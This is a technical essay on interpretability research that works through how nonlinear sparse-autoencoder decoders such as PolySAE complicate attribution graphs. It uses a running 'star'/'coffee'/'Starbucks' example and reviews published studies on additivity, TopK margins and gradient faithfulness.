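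The frozen slopes are right for small changes to the code but can be badly wrong for larger ones. Ameisen and colleagues test their graphs by changing whole groups of related latents, and often have to set them to negative multiples of their activations because setting them to zero has too little effect on the output. If "star" and "coffee" were in one group, reversing both signs would leave their product unchanged. The pre-activation would fall from 6 to 0, as if both latents were off, whereas the frozen slopes predict a fall of 18. Ameisen and colleagues treat the effects further along the path as the real test, because with a linear decoder such a change is almost certain to confirm a direct edge. With a nonlinear decoder, direct edges need testing too.

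Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) already used edges that depend on a local slope in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. They wanted to find which attention heads carry each edge, but the number of chains of heads between two transcoder latents grows exponentially with the number of layers separating them. They therefore trained SAEs on the residual stream at every layer and computed gradients between neighbouring layers. These gradients pass through the model's own MLPs, so the edges are slopes of a nonlinear function even though the decoders are linear. Kamath and colleagues warn that these edges may be uninterpretable or specific to one prompt. Their interventions confirmed several mechanisms but mostly tested attention, so they provide little evidence about how far one can trust the slopes.

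A nonlinear decoder would also affect both ends of each edge in graphs of this kind. Kamath and colleagues use the target's decoder direction, instead of its encoder vector, at the far end of an edge. If neither the source nor the target has a fixed decoder direction, the edge depends on the other latents active at both ends.

An attention head multiplies an attention pattern by the vectors it moves. Attribution graphs freeze only the pattern, which is different from freezing the slope. The vectors can still vary, and their contributions add up. To do the same for PolySAE, we would freeze one of the two factors in p_q² and two of the three in p_q³. The edge is then the integrated-gradients score from a zero baseline, which is 3.5 for "star" and 2.5 for "coffee". It needs no intercept and still takes only one backward pass. Freezing the slope gives the other score compared earlier, so software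 that does this by mistake would return 5 and 4 without warning.

### Integrated-gradients edges

Non-polynomial decoders have no such shortcut, but one existing method would work for any of them. In *SCALAR*, Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues (2025) compare dictionaries by how few connections they need between two layers. They decode the latents of the earlier SAE, run the model from there to the later SAE, and encode the result. Each later latent is then a function of the earlier ones, and they apply integrated gradients to that function. They rank the connections by the root mean square of their scores over many samples.

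To test the ranking, they keep only the strongest n connections. For each later latent, they zero the earlier latents not connected to it, decode the rest, run the model segment and encode again, keeping only that one latent's value. After assembling all the later latents this way, they compare the model's output probabilities with the original ones. They repeat the test for different values of n.

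They tried this on three kinds of SAE, all with linear decoders. In their Staircase SAEs, each layer's dictionary includes the latents of all earlier layers. Across transformer blocks in a toy language model with 216,000 parameters, these scored 63% better than ordinary TopK SAEs when measured relative to the number of possible connections, but 29% worse in absolute terms. On GPT-2 Small, the relative improvement was 39%. Computing a single score for the toy model from 50 prompts took about 100 minutes on an Apple M4 computer.

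For a nonlinear decoder, only the decoding step would change. However, the root mean square discards the sign, so a connection that promotes a latent on some prompts and suppresses it on others looks strong and consistent. Such reversals could be common when latents interact. The scores are also computed for the later latent's value after TopK, which can jump, so they need not add up unless one attributes the pre-activation instead.

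The test would remain valid, because it runs the actual decoder, but the scores used to order the cuts would be less reliable. For example, cutting the edge from "coffee" lowers the Starbucks latent's pre-activation by 4, although the edge's integrated-gradients score is 2.5.

### Nodes for pairs and triples

Another option is to leave interactions undivided and give each interacting group its own node. A node for "star" and "coffee" would have the activation z_1 z_2 = 2 and a virtual weight of 1.5. The Starbucks latent then receives edges of 2 and 1 from the single latents and 3 from the pair. The virtual weights are constant again, since the decoder's coefficients don't change with the prompt. In PolySAE, the edges are the Möbius coefficients from the previous section. PolySAE's decoder also contains squares and cubes, so the nodes for single latents and pairs have several fixed weights,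 one for each combination of powers.

Kamath and colleagues already explain attention using pairs of latents. Like Ge and colleagues, they expand the attention score before the softmax into terms that each pair a latent at the query token, which receives information, with a latent at the key token, which supplies it. They also include a bias and an error on each side so that the terms add up to the score, and they rank the terms by size.

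In one example, Kamath and colleagues ask Claude 3.5 Haiku whether a banana is yellow. In some attention heads, "yellow" at the query and "banana" at the key together raise the score, while "red" and "banana" lower it. In other heads, the signs are reversed. A list of single latents would not show this, because the effect of "banana" depends on the colour. When they weakened "yellow" and added "red" in the input to these heads, the model's answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The pairs don't fully explain attention, because tokens also compete for it in the softmax, and Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to find the important competitors.

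For MLPs, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, show that pair coefficients can be informative without any prompt. A bilinear MLP multiplies two linear projections of its input entry by entry, so each output is a weighted sum of products of two inputs. Given SAEs before and after the layer, the pre-activation of a later latent c is, apart from biases and reconstruction errors,

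Σ b_abc z_a z_b

where the coefficients b_abc depend only on the weights of the MLP and the SAEs. With this formula, they found a small circuit in a language model that reverses the sentiment of the next token after a negation such as "not".

In both cases the model itself multiplies the latents, whereas in PolySAE the dictionary does. The precedents show that researchers can read edges from pairs of latents, but not that PolySAE's pairs are equally meaningful.

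The main obstacle is the number of nodes. Each position has 2,016 pairs and 41,664 triples, so on a 50-token prompt a layer would have 2.2 million nodes instead of 3,200, and each node could have edges to many later latents. The full table of weights is even larger, with about 2.2 trillion pair coefficients between two layers (134 million pairs times 16,384 possible targets). Most of these coefficients presumably never matter because the latents involved are not active together.

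Many of the pairs may be negligible. Koromilas and colleagues measured a pair's strength by the length of its interaction vector, ignoring the activations. Among the 10,000 latents with the largest total activation, only 292,361 of roughly 50 million pairs (about 0.6%) had a non-negligible strength. At the same rate, only about 12 of the 2,016 pairs at a position would need a node. This is a reasonable first guess, since they found almost no correlation between a pair's strength and how often its latents occur together. It is only a guess, though, because activations vary in size and many small interactions can add up.

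Pair nodes also merely postpone the division of credit. The pair of "star" and "coffee" contributes 3 to the Starbucks latent. To trace those 3 units back to earlier layers, an analyst must either divide them between the two latents or stop at the pair.

### One node for the remainder

The simplest repair keeps only the linear terms as edges and collects all other terms in one node for each target. In the example, "star" and "coffee" have edges of 2 and 1, and the remainder is 3. Virtual weights between latents stay fixed, and the edges and the remainder add up to the pre-activation.

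The remainder resembles the reconstruction errors that attribution graphs already contain. Ameisen and colleagues describe a prompt that hides a request for malware in oddly capitalised text. Almost all the nodes on the disguised words were errors, so the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused. A large remainder would interrupt a path in the same way. Nothing in PolySAE's training encourages a small remainder: λ₂ starts at −0.5 and λ₃ at 0.5, and the decoder has no weight decay.

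The remainder, unlike the error, is a known function of the latents, so treating it as a constant would give the wrong prediction for an intervention. Removing "star" would seem to lower the pre-activation by 2, but it actually lowers it by 5. A better graph would recalculate the remainder after each change, which requires only the decoder.

| Repair | Star | Coffee | Other entries | Are virtual weights fixed across prompts? |
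|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen slope | 5 | 4 | Intercept: −3 | No |
| Integrated gradients | 3.5 | 2.5 | None | No |
| Nodes for pairs and triples | 2 | 1 | Pair: 3 | Yes |
| One remainder node | 2 | 1 | Remainder: 3 | Yes, for the linear edges |

### Sixty-four shared modes

PolySAE allows a compromise between thousands of interaction nodes and a single remainder, because all its products pass through the same 64 channels. For a target with vector w, the quadratic part of the pre-activation is λ₂ Σ p_q² (w·C₂q). If U₂ stands for the first 64 columns of U, this equals

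zᵀ U₂ diag(λ₂ C₂ᵀw) U₂ᵀ z

The matrix between zᵀ and z has 16,384 rows and columns and contains the target's coefficients for all pairs. Now multiply this matrix by u_q, one of the columns of U₂. The columns are orthonormal, so U₂ᵀu_q has a 1 in position q and zeros elsewhere. The product is therefore

λ₂ (w·C₂q) u_q

This means u_q is an eigenvector of the matrix, with eigenvalue λ₂ (w·C₂q). Only the eigenvalue depends on the target, so all targets have the same 64 eigenvectors, or *modes*, and can share one set of 64 mode nodes at each position.

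The value of mode q is the channel value p_q, a plain weighted sum of the latents. Its edge to a target is

λ₂ p_q² (w·C₂q) + λ₃ p_q³ (w·C₃q)

which includes the cubic terms as well. A mode thus works much like an ordinary latent. Its inputs add up with fixed weights, a nonlinear function acts on the total, and the results reach each target with fixed weights. The linear edges and the mode edges together add up exactly to the pre-activation.

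Suppose 64 latents at one position feed 64 latents in the next layer. A linear decoder needs 4,096 edges. A decoder with 64 modes needs 12,288, made up of 4,096 linear edges, 4,096 from latents to modes and 4,096 from modes to targets. Using a separate node for each pair and triple of latents would require about 2.8 million edges to the same targets. The reduction is larger for attention scores, which multiply the contents of two positions. If each position has 64 latents and 64 modes, one score has 16,384 terms, compared with 1.9 billion using separate nodes for pairs and triples.

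However, modes mix latents in unfamiliar ways. In the running example, the interaction matrix has eigenvectors (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, with eigenvalues 0.75 and −0.75. At the code (2, 1), the first mode contributes 3.375 and the second −0.375, which add up to 3. If "star" stays at 2 but "coffee" is inactive, the modes contribute 1.5 and −1.5. The graph then shows two sizeable edges that cancel, even though the two latents don't interact.

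Pearce and colleagues decompose the pair coefficients of a bilinear MLP into eigenvectors in the same way, separately for each output direction. In classifiers of handwritten digits, only a few eigenvalues were large, and the leading eigenvectors resembled strokes of the digit. Keeping only a few eigenvectors hardly reduced accuracy. In their language model, low-rank approximations correlated well with the actual values of many output latents. But different outputs of a bilinear MLP generally have different eigenvectors, so the number of nodes grows with the number of targets. PolySAE avoids this because it squares each projection instead of multiplying two different ones, and keeps the projections orthonormal.

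*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) applies a similar idea to attention. It splits the query-key space into interpretable low-rank parts, then calculates how much each part contributes to an attention score and how much of the score remains unexplained.

Nobody has shown that PolySAE's modes are interpretable. Koromilas and colleagues asked a language model to judge pairs of latents, not modes. Each mode can give weight to all 16,384 latents, and orthonormality doesn't make those weights sparse. The modes are at least well defined if no two columns of C₂ are equal. Rotating them would then bring back products between modes, so no other orthonormal set gives the same quadratic terms as a sum of squares. This holds for the whole dictionary, but the modes are no longer orthonormal when restricted to the 64 latents active on one token. Their edges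 still add up exactly, but the restricted modes are not the eigenvectors of the smaller matrix of quadratic terms for those latents.

Sharing modes would help most when a researcher compares several targets on the same prompt. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) build attribution graphs for probes, which are directions in activation space that a classifier uses to detect a concept. For toxicity in Gemma-2-2B, removing the nodes found only in the probe's graph lowered the average probe score from 103 to 41 without changing any predicted token. Removing the nodes found only in the predicted token's graph changed every prediction but barely affected the probe score. The paper's transcoders have linear decoders. If the decoders had PolySAE's form instead, both graphs could use the same modes and the same edges into them, and only the edges from the modes to the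 two targets would differ.

### Longer paths

These repairs concern single edges, but an attribution graph also has to show which nodes influence the output through intermediate latents. For pruning, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each target to sum to one. If A is the matrix of rescaled edges, A² contains the products of edges along all two-step paths, A³ along all three-step paths, and so on. The sum of all these matrices is (I − A)⁻¹ − I, which they use to decide which nodes to keep. They then remove the weakest edges between those nodes.

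Multiplying edges makes sense if effects compose linearly. With a linear decoder and a fixed set of active latents, they do. The product of the virtual weights along a path gives the path's exact effect in the local replacement model, and adding the products over all paths gives the total effect. (Taking absolute values already makes pruning approximate, because paths with opposite signs no longer cancel.)

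To see what happens with interactions, let the Starbucks latent have an activation of M = 6 and feed a latent in a later layer whose pre-activation is M²/6, which is also 6. The different methods give these results:

| Method | Star | Coffee | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of frozen slopes, times activation | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| Product of integrated-gradients shares | 3.5 | 2.5 | 6 |
| Integrated gradients over the whole path | 3.42 | 2.58 | 6 |
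| Actual drop when the latent is removed | 5.83 | 5.33 | – |

The frozen slopes overstate the total threefold. As a function of "star" and "coffee", the final pre-activation is 6, with 1.5 coming from terms of degree two, 3 from degree three and 1.5 from degree four. The frozen slopes multiply each term by its degree, which gives 3 + 9 + 6 = 18. Applying integrated gradients at each node and multiplying the shares gives the correct total and a result close to integrated gradients over the whole path. But the two methods are not equivalent, and neither predicts what happens when a latent is removed.

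Rescaling the edges before multiplying them hides the excess in the total but distorts the comparison between paths. Suppose a third latent adds 3 to the Starbucks latent's pre-activation without interacting with anything, so it accounts for a third of the new total of 9. With frozen slopes, the edges are 5, 4 and 3, so its share of their sum is only a quarter. If the same thing happens at each of four steps, the path gets less than a third of the influence it should have. Pruning would therefore tend to remove latents that act alone and keep those that interact.

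The problem grows quickly with depth. If the set of active latents is fixed, each quadratic decoder doubles the highest possible degree, so L decoders in a row give a polynomial of degree 2^L in the first layer's latents. Twelve decoders, one for each layer of GPT-2 Small, would give degree 4,096. With cubic terms, as in PolySAE, the degree would be 3¹², or 531,441. Attribution with frozen slopes counts a term of the highest degree as many times as its degree. Terms of low degree may dominate because the residual stream also carries each layer's output unchanged, but nobody has measured this.

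Integrated gradients over the whole path would avoid the overcount but take more computation. Gauss–Legendre quadrature needs 2^(L−1) points to guarantee an exact result for L quadratic decoders, which is 2 points for two decoders but 2,048 for twelve. Fewer points might be accurate enough if the high-degree terms are small. However, latents switch on and off between the zero baseline and the actual code, so the function is not a single polynomial and the guarantee does not hold.

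A researcher could instead cut edges and run the network again, as Fillingham and colleagues do. This measures the effect of a path without multiplying anything, but every later latent with its own set of inputs needs a separate run through that part of the model.

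## How large are attribution errors already with linear decoders?

A nonlinear decoder would add errors to attribution methods that are already approximate. How much that matters depends on how far attribution scores currently are from the results of real interventions. All known measurements of this gap use linear decoders. If later layers already make latents interact strongly, a few more interactions from the decoder might hardly matter.

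### Do the effects of single latents add up?

Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measured how latents combine once the rest of the model has processed them. For each prompt, they drew 384 random subsets of an SAE's 16 most active latents. For each subset, they subtracted the decoded contributions of the other latents from the activation, left everything else in place, including the reconstruction error, and ran the remaining layers. They fitted simple models to the results for 256 subsets and tested them on the other 128.

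The simplest model gives each latent one fixed effect and adds up the effects of the latents that remain. The first-order *SAE Additivity Residual*, SAR₁, is the share of the response's variance across random subsets that the best such model leaves unexplained. SAR₂ is the share that remains when the model also has a term for every pair. If each latent has an even chance of staying in the subset, Ma and colleagues prove that

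SAR_r = Σ (¼)^|B| (mean interaction of B)² / variance

where B runs over all sets of more than r latents. The mean interaction of B is its interaction term averaged over the presence and absence of the other latents.

The main experiments covered six behaviours in Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B, such as copying a name, choosing a verb form and recalling a fact. Tests on other layers and four smaller models brought the total to 57 settings, and the median SAR₁ was positive in all of them. It stayed below 10⁻¹² in control runs that replaced the rest of the model with a linear readout.

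Many of the residuals are small. At the main layer of each model, the medians ranged from 1.5% to 8.2%. They were usually larger in earlier layers, where more of the model's computation remains. For copying in GPT-2 Small, the median was 30% at layer 4 and 1.3% at layer 10. But for copying in Llama, the median rose from 20% at layer 8 to 26% at layer 27.

The latents are also better units for this purpose than arbitrary mixtures of them. Ma and colleagues randomly rotated the 16 contributions while preserving their sum and span. The latents had a lower median residual than the rotated versions in all 18 comparisons, though the difference was sometimes negligible. For subject–verb agreement in Mistral, the medians were 0.0218 for the latents and 0.1196 for the rotated versions. For number comparison in the same model, they were 0.0646 and 0.0656.

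To test whether these residuals matter in practice, the researchers ranked the held-out subsets by predicted response and compared this with the actual ranking. The average rank correlation was 0.9782 with single effects and 0.9959 with pairs. Pairs improved the correlation in all 18 combinations of model and behaviour. They also did better than the same number of randomly chosen three-way terms, so the improvement doesn't come merely from having more coefficients.

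The errors were much larger in a steering experiment on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Ma and colleagues added up to 16 published steering directions at different layers of Llama and measured accuracy on 1,400 questions. SAR₁ was 0.64. Adding pairs raised the rank correlation from 0.5874 to 0.7790. By subject, the correlation rose from 0.32 to 0.71 in chemistry but fell from 0.51 to 0.42 in law. Some of this variation may be noise, because each subject had only 100 questions and accuracy changes only when an answer changes.

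### What a small residual can hide

SAR₁ can be low even when an interaction contributes much of the readout. In the running example, the readout is 0, 2, 1 or 6, depending on whether "star" and "coffee" are each present or absent. Its variance over these four cases is 5.1875, and the interaction of 3 contributes 3²/16 = 0.5625, so SAR₁ is about 0.108. Yet the interaction supplies half of the readout when both latents are active.

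The best additive fit absorbs much of the interaction. It gives "star" an effect of 3.5 and "coffee" an effect of 2.5, with a constant of −0.75. These effects are the Shapley values, each of which includes half of the interaction. The fit is off by only 0.75 in every case.

The effect is stronger with more latents. Suppose that 16 latents contribute nothing alone but every pair contributes 1, so the full set produces 120. A random subset usually has between 6 and 10 latents, and over that range the number of pairs grows almost linearly with the number of latents, so SAR₁ is only 1/31, or about 3%, even though the whole response consists of interactions. Removing one latent from the full set lowers the response by 15, so the 16 single ablations add up to 240, twice the correct total.

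The small residuals that Ma and colleagues report therefore show that an additive model fitted to random subsets predicts other random subsets well, but not that effects estimated from gradients or single ablations at the full code sum to the combined effect. Interactions of mixed sign would leave a larger residual than in this example, but we can't tell from SAR₁ alone which kind of interaction a model has.

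The residual also depends on how many latents the experiment includes. When Ma and colleagues increased the number from 6 to 20 in Gemma-3 1B, SAR₁ for number comparison rose from 0.046 to 0.087.

### Separating the decoder from the rest of the model

Ma and colleagues prove that SAR₁ is zero if the model's response is affine (linear plus a constant) over the activations tested, so any residual in their experiments must come from the layers after the dictionary. But the proof also requires the activation to be a sum of one fixed contribution per latent. An additive decoder with curved parts meets this condition because each latent is either at its full activation or at zero. An interacting decoder does not, so it can leave a residual even when the readout is linear, as with the 0.108 for "star" and "coffee".

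This failure suggests a way to find out where interactions come from. No known publication has run the following test, but it needs only the definitions above. For each subset S, let the decoder reconstruct the activation from the code with the removed latents set to zero, and add the original reconstruction error. Then measure SAR₁ in three ways:

- **Decoder alone:** keep the actual decoder and replace the rest of the model with a linear readout, using the gradient of the behaviour at the original activation.
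- **Model alone:** keep the rest of the model and replace the decoder's output with a sum of one fixed vector per latent.
- **Both:** keep the actual decoder and the actual model.

The fixed vectors should reproduce the original activation when all the selected latents are present, and the decoder's output without them when they are all absent. We can get such vectors by applying integrated gradients to each entry of the reconstruction, going from one of these codes to the other. With a linear decoder, these vectors are the usual contributions, so the first measurement is zero and the other two are equal.

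Suppose that, with an interacting decoder, the rest of the model depends only on r, the pre-activation of the Starbucks latent. The table shows two possible later computations. The additive replacement changes the values of r from 0, 2, 1 and 6 to 0, 3.5, 2.5 and 6.

| Later computation | Decoder alone | Model alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| r²/6 | 0.108 | 0.103 | 0.269 |
| √r | 0.108 | 0.076 | 0.0001 |

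In the first row, the decoder and the model reinforce each other, so the combined residual is larger than the sum of the separate ones. Adding the decoder's interactions raises SAR₁ by 0.108 with a linear readout and by 0.166 with the actual model. As with the latents, the credit each receives depends on the order in which they are added, so it is better to report all three numbers than to divide the credit into two shares. In the second row, the square root almost exactly cancels the decoder's interaction. Running only the usual experiment would suggest that the latents don't interact, although every edge into the Starbucks latent depends on the other latent.

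For PolySAE, the decoder's own residual can be computed from the Möbius coefficients without running the model. With a linear readout, its SAR₃ is exactly zero, so any residual beyond triples must involve the later layers. Estimating that residual would require more data than Ma and colleagues collected. They fitted their model to 256 subsets, but a model with all terms up to triples of 16 latents has 697 coefficients.

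If the test varies only 16 of 64 active latents, it examines only 120 of the 2,016 pairs, and interactions between the 16 and the 48 that stay on look like individual effects. Weaker interventions don't help to separate the model's nonlinearity from the decoder's. Ma and colleagues found that removing only half of each contribution lowered SAR₁ in eight of nine settings, as one would expect if the model is closer to linear over short distances. But the decoder's residual also shrinks, from 0.108 to 0.019 if we halve "star" and "coffee" instead of removing them.

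### When an intervention changes which latents are active

An attribution graph also has to predict later latents, which can switch on or off. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, measured how often they switch with TopK encoders. The experiments used pairs of SAEs on neighbouring layers of small language models, with the model's own attention and MLP between them.

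Suppose an encoder keeps the two highest-scoring of three latents, whose scores are 9, 4 and 3.9. An intervention lowers the second score by 0.2. The third latent then replaces the second, so the code changes from (9, 4, 0) to (9, 0, 3.9). A standard graph keeps the original selection and predicts (9, 3.8, 0). All its scores are correct, but the error in its predicted code is 97% as large as the actual change in the code.

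In such cases, the important quantity is the *margin*, the distance a latent's score must move before the selection changes. Li's *margin graph* uses the same derivatives as the standard graph, but it keeps the predicted scores of all latents, including inactive ones, and reapplies the TopK rule to them. Its prediction is exact whenever the layers between the two dictionaries respond linearly to the intervention.

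On five public TopK pairs, setting one latent to zero changed the next layer's selection in 74 to 89% of cases. When it did, the latents that entered or left accounted for 73 to 84% of the squared change in the code on average. For one pair on Pythia-70M, the median error relative to the actual change was 0.739 with the standard graph and 0.121 with the margin graph. Predicting no change would give an error of 1, so the standard graph recovered little of the change. The other four pairs showed similar improvements with the margin graph.

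The problem comes mainly from the jump in TopK. With a pair of ReLU dictionaries, latents also crossed zero in 69% of ablations, but they crossed gradually and accounted for only 5% of the squared change. The median errors were 0.075 and 0.022. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the ReLU and TopK dictionaries also differed in their training. Small interventions also produced smaller errors. When Li reduced a latent by a tenth instead of removing it, the standard graph's error on the Pythia pair was only 0.017.

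Selecting the active latents again doesn't correct the derivatives. When Li removed all 16 active latents at once, the margin graph had an error of 0.670, slightly worse than the standard graph's 0.631. Integrated gradients with five evaluations, followed by a new selection, reduced the error to 0.124. A researcher who only wants the new latent code can run the layer again, which is exact and was 3.5 times faster than the margin graph for 48 interventions on a GPU.

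### Better codes but worse predictions of behaviour

Li tested whether a better prediction of the code also gives a better prediction of what the model does, using subject–verb agreement and the same Pythia-70M pair. For each graph, Li inserted the predicted code at the later layer, kept the reconstruction error from before the intervention and ran the rest of the model. Li then compared the resulting change in the logit difference between the right and wrong verb forms with the change the real intervention caused.

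| Inserted code | Mean error in logits |
|---|---|
| Standard graph | 0.146 |
| No change | 0.237 |
| Exact code after the intervention | 0.269 |
| Margin graph | 0.285 |

Even the exact code does badly in the third row, so the margin graph's predictions are not the main problem. When one latent replaces another, the decoder removes one direction and adds a different one, each with a size near the cutoff. On the public TopK pairs, this decoded change was typically 1.25 to 1.72 times as large as the whole change in the activation. The real activation moves less because the reconstruction error also changes and cancels the excess. Li's test held the error constant, so the excess reached the output. The standard graph avoids this excess because it leaves out the replacement.

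Attribution graphs also hold reconstruction errors constant. With TopK dictionaries, a graph could therefore correctly predict which latents change and still give the wrong effect on the output. Li found the same problem over two successive layers. Predicting the middle code, decoding it and continuing from there gave errors of 0.884 with the standard graph and 0.999 with the margin graph. Following the derivative through the residual stream without decoding gave an error of 0.053, but this method bypasses the intermediate latents that a circuit is supposed to contain. The output test covers only one task and one small model, so it is unclear how general the problem is.

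### How reliable are gradients for real interventions?

Despite the results so far, first-order estimates do well when the readout is the model's output and the intervention is small. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, compared two ways of predicting an intervention's effect. One multiplies the model's gradient at the activation by the change the intervention makes. The other uses the slope of a linear probe fitted to predict the output from a latent's activation across many prompts. They tested both on GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama-3.1-8B, each with one SAE, and drew on eleven tasks such as naming capitals and simple addition.

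When ablating a single latent had any effect, the gradient predicted the right sign in 91 to 97% of cases, depending on the model. The probe was right in 17 to 35% of cases, counting predictions of zero as wrong. For small steering steps, the gradient's prediction and the measured effect were almost the same size. The gradient still usually predicted the right sign when the step was as large as a latent's highest observed activation. At five times that size, the measured effect differed from the prediction by more than half for most latents.

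In one example, Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the latent that a statistical method ranked first barely changed this probability, but removing the one it ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. Estimates from one backward pass closely matched both results.

Guo and colleagues split the probe's error into three terms. The first is the difference between a slope fitted across prompts and the model's average local slope. The second arises because activations that vary together across prompts don't move together in an intervention. The third appears if the size of the change and the model's sensitivity to it are correlated across prompts. All three come from using correlations to predict interventions, so they would remain even if every decoder were linear.

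### Agreement between scores is weak evidence

Attribution scores did much worse in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026). The study used film reviews from the SST-2 sentiment dataset and an SAE on layer 7 of GPT-2 Small. Xie and Al-Moubayed trained two probes, one linear and one a small neural network, to predict sentiment from the SAE's code. They explained the probes with SHAP (which estimates Shapley values), integrated gradients and gradient-times-input. They then ablated or steered latents in GPT-2 itself and measured how the logit for "wonderful" changed relative to the logit for "awful".

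With the linear probe, the three methods gave identical scores, as they should. With the neural probe, their rankings of 116 latents correlated with each other at 0.42 to 0.80, but with the size of the steering effects at only 0.20 to 0.28. Correlations between signed scores and signed effects were close to zero or slightly negative, and none was statistically significant.

These low correlations could arise even if SHAP and integrated gradients calculate the right thing, because the scores explain a probe, whereas the interventions test the language model, which may use different latents to choose between the two words. The contrast with the gradient results of Guo and colleagues suggests that this mismatch matters a lot, though the studies also differ in their tasks, models and measures. Agreement between attribution methods is therefore weak evidence that any of them identifies causes,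 since they can agree because they explain the same wrong function.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew where the sentiment had changed. When they added a positive or negative clause, SHAP separated the latents that had changed from randomly chosen ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.792, where 0.5 is chance. When they deleted a sentiment word, the AUROC was 0.520. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion changes many latents, each by too little to detect. The study covers one layer of one small model, and most of the associations it tested were not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

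### Which errors would a nonlinear decoder make worse?

A nonlinear decoder would not change the mismatch between a probe and the model, because explaining the wrong readout is a mistake however the dictionary reconstructs the activation.

A nonlinear decoder would make slopes less reliable for single ablations, but this error is easy to avoid. With a linear decoder, we can carry the gradient back to the latent and multiply it by the latent's activation, or we can run the decoder with and without the latent and multiply the change in its output by the gradient with respect to that output. Both methods give the same number when the latent's contribution is linear, but they differ when it is nonlinear. For example, the first method, gradient-times-activation, counts a squared term twice, while the second counts it once. The second method needs one extra decoder run per latent and leaves only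 the error from later layers, which Guo and colleagues found to be modest for moderate changes.

The effect of ablating several latents together is harder to predict. The margin graph predicts it by summing derivatives computed once for each latent. With an interacting decoder, the changes from ablating each latent separately don't sum to the change from ablating them together, even before the next layer. Each group of latents would need its own decoder run and derivative.

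Steering also becomes less predictable. With a linear decoder, adding a fixed amount to a latent changes the activation by the same vector on every prompt, so the third term of Guo and colleagues' decomposition is zero for steering. If the decoder lets latents interact, that vector depends on the rest of the code, and the third term can be nonzero. When it is, multiplying the average gradient by the average change no longer gives the average effect.

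Changes in selection come from the encoder, which PolySAE leaves as it is in an ordinary SAE. There is no obvious reason for its latents to switch more often, but each switch would also change the virtual weights of the latents that stay active. Updating a graph would therefore require recalculating the edges from those latents as well as selecting latents again. It is unknown whether product terms would make the cancelling changes in the reconstruction error larger or smaller.

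How much the decoder's errors matter depends on the effect being measured. For the effect of an early layer on the final output, the later layers may already leave 20 to 30% of the variance unexplained by single latents, so a modest contribution from the decoder could be hard to notice. But a linear decoder makes the direct edges of a transcoder graph exact in the local replacement model, so any interaction in the decoder would be their only source of error.

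## Does an interaction in the decoder correspond to one in the model?

A decoder can reproduce an activation exactly by multiplying latents, even if the network never computes that product. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs its own input, at a point where the network passes the residual stream unchanged to the next layer. If the decoder multiplies the "star" and "coffee" latents there, the product may summarise a computation in an earlier layer, or it may only be a convenient way to represent the activation.

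### Two descriptions of one activation

In the running example, the readout of 6 consists of 2 from "star" alone, 1 from "coffee" alone and 3 from their product. A linear dictionary can describe the same activation with a third latent, "Starbucks", whose direction supplies the 3. Both dictionaries reconstruct the activation perfectly, but they lead to different circuits.

| | Linear dictionary with a "Starbucks" latent | Dictionary with a product term |
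|---|---|---|
| Active latents | "star", "coffee", "Starbucks" | "star", "coffee" |
| Source of the extra 3 units | A latent with incoming edges of its own | The decoder |
| Drop in the readout when "star" is set to zero | 2 | 5 |

The first circuit implies that an earlier step has already recognised the company, and its graph shows what activated the "Starbucks" latent. The second implies that the two parts are enough to explain the compound. Its graph has no node for the step that combined them, because the combination happens inside the dictionary.

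Setting "star" to zero in each dictionary can't show which circuit is right, because the two edits change the activation differently. In the linear dictionary, the edit removes only the "star" direction, while in the nonlinear one it also removes the product's contribution. If the readout is linear, it falls by 2 after the first edit and by 5 after the second, as each dictionary predicts, however the network produced the activation.

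A researcher can distinguish the two accounts by removing whatever activates "star" at an earlier layer. If the network combines the two concepts, the third component of the activation also disappears, and the readout falls by 5. If the network retrieves the company's vector directly from its name, that component stays, and the readout falls by only 2. In the second case, the dictionary with the product term reconstructs an activation that is 3 units short, and the shortfall becomes part of the reconstruction error. A linear dictionary can describe either case, with an edge from the earlier "star" latent to "Starbucks" in the first and no such edge in the second.

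Direct retrieval is a realistic possibility. If the tokeniser has a single token for a name, the name has a single embedding and no layer needs to assemble it from parts. Its vector may still overlap with the encoder's directions for "star" and "coffee" and so activate both. Say the network holds one vector s, and the encoder reads activations of 2 and 1 from it. The decoder can then reproduce s exactly with the interaction vector

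c = (s − 2d_1 − d_2)/2

even though the network never represented the two concepts separately.

In this case, a researcher could detect the mistake by comparing contexts in which the vector has different strengths. If another context halves s, the code becomes (1, 0.5), ignoring the encoder's bias. The linear parts also halve, but the product falls from 2 to 0.5, so the reconstruction has only half of the component along c that it needs. The researcher could therefore use ordinary text, without intervening in the model, to check whether this component grows with the product of the activations or in proportion to the activations themselves.

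### Transcoders imitate a step of the network

A product in a transcoder's decoder would be easier to interpret, because the transcoder imitates an MLP, which performs a computation between its input and its output. One can run the MLP on four versions of an input, containing both concepts, only the first, only the second, or neither, and compare the interaction in its outputs with the one in the transcoder.

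Even a good match would not prove that the MLP multiplies. The functions z_1 z_2 and ReLU(z_1 + z_2 − 1) are equal whenever both latents are either 0 or 1, but at (0.5, 0.5) they are 0.25 and 0, and at (2, 2) they are 4 and 3. A transcoder trained mostly on values near 0 and 1 could therefore capture a real interaction between two latents but give it the wrong functional form. This question does not arise for attention scores or bilinear MLPs, which multiply by design.

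PolySAE is an autoencoder, so the published evidence for it can't come from such a comparison. That evidence consists of statistics on the interaction weights, ratings by a language model and a steering experiment.

### Strong pairs and frequent pairs

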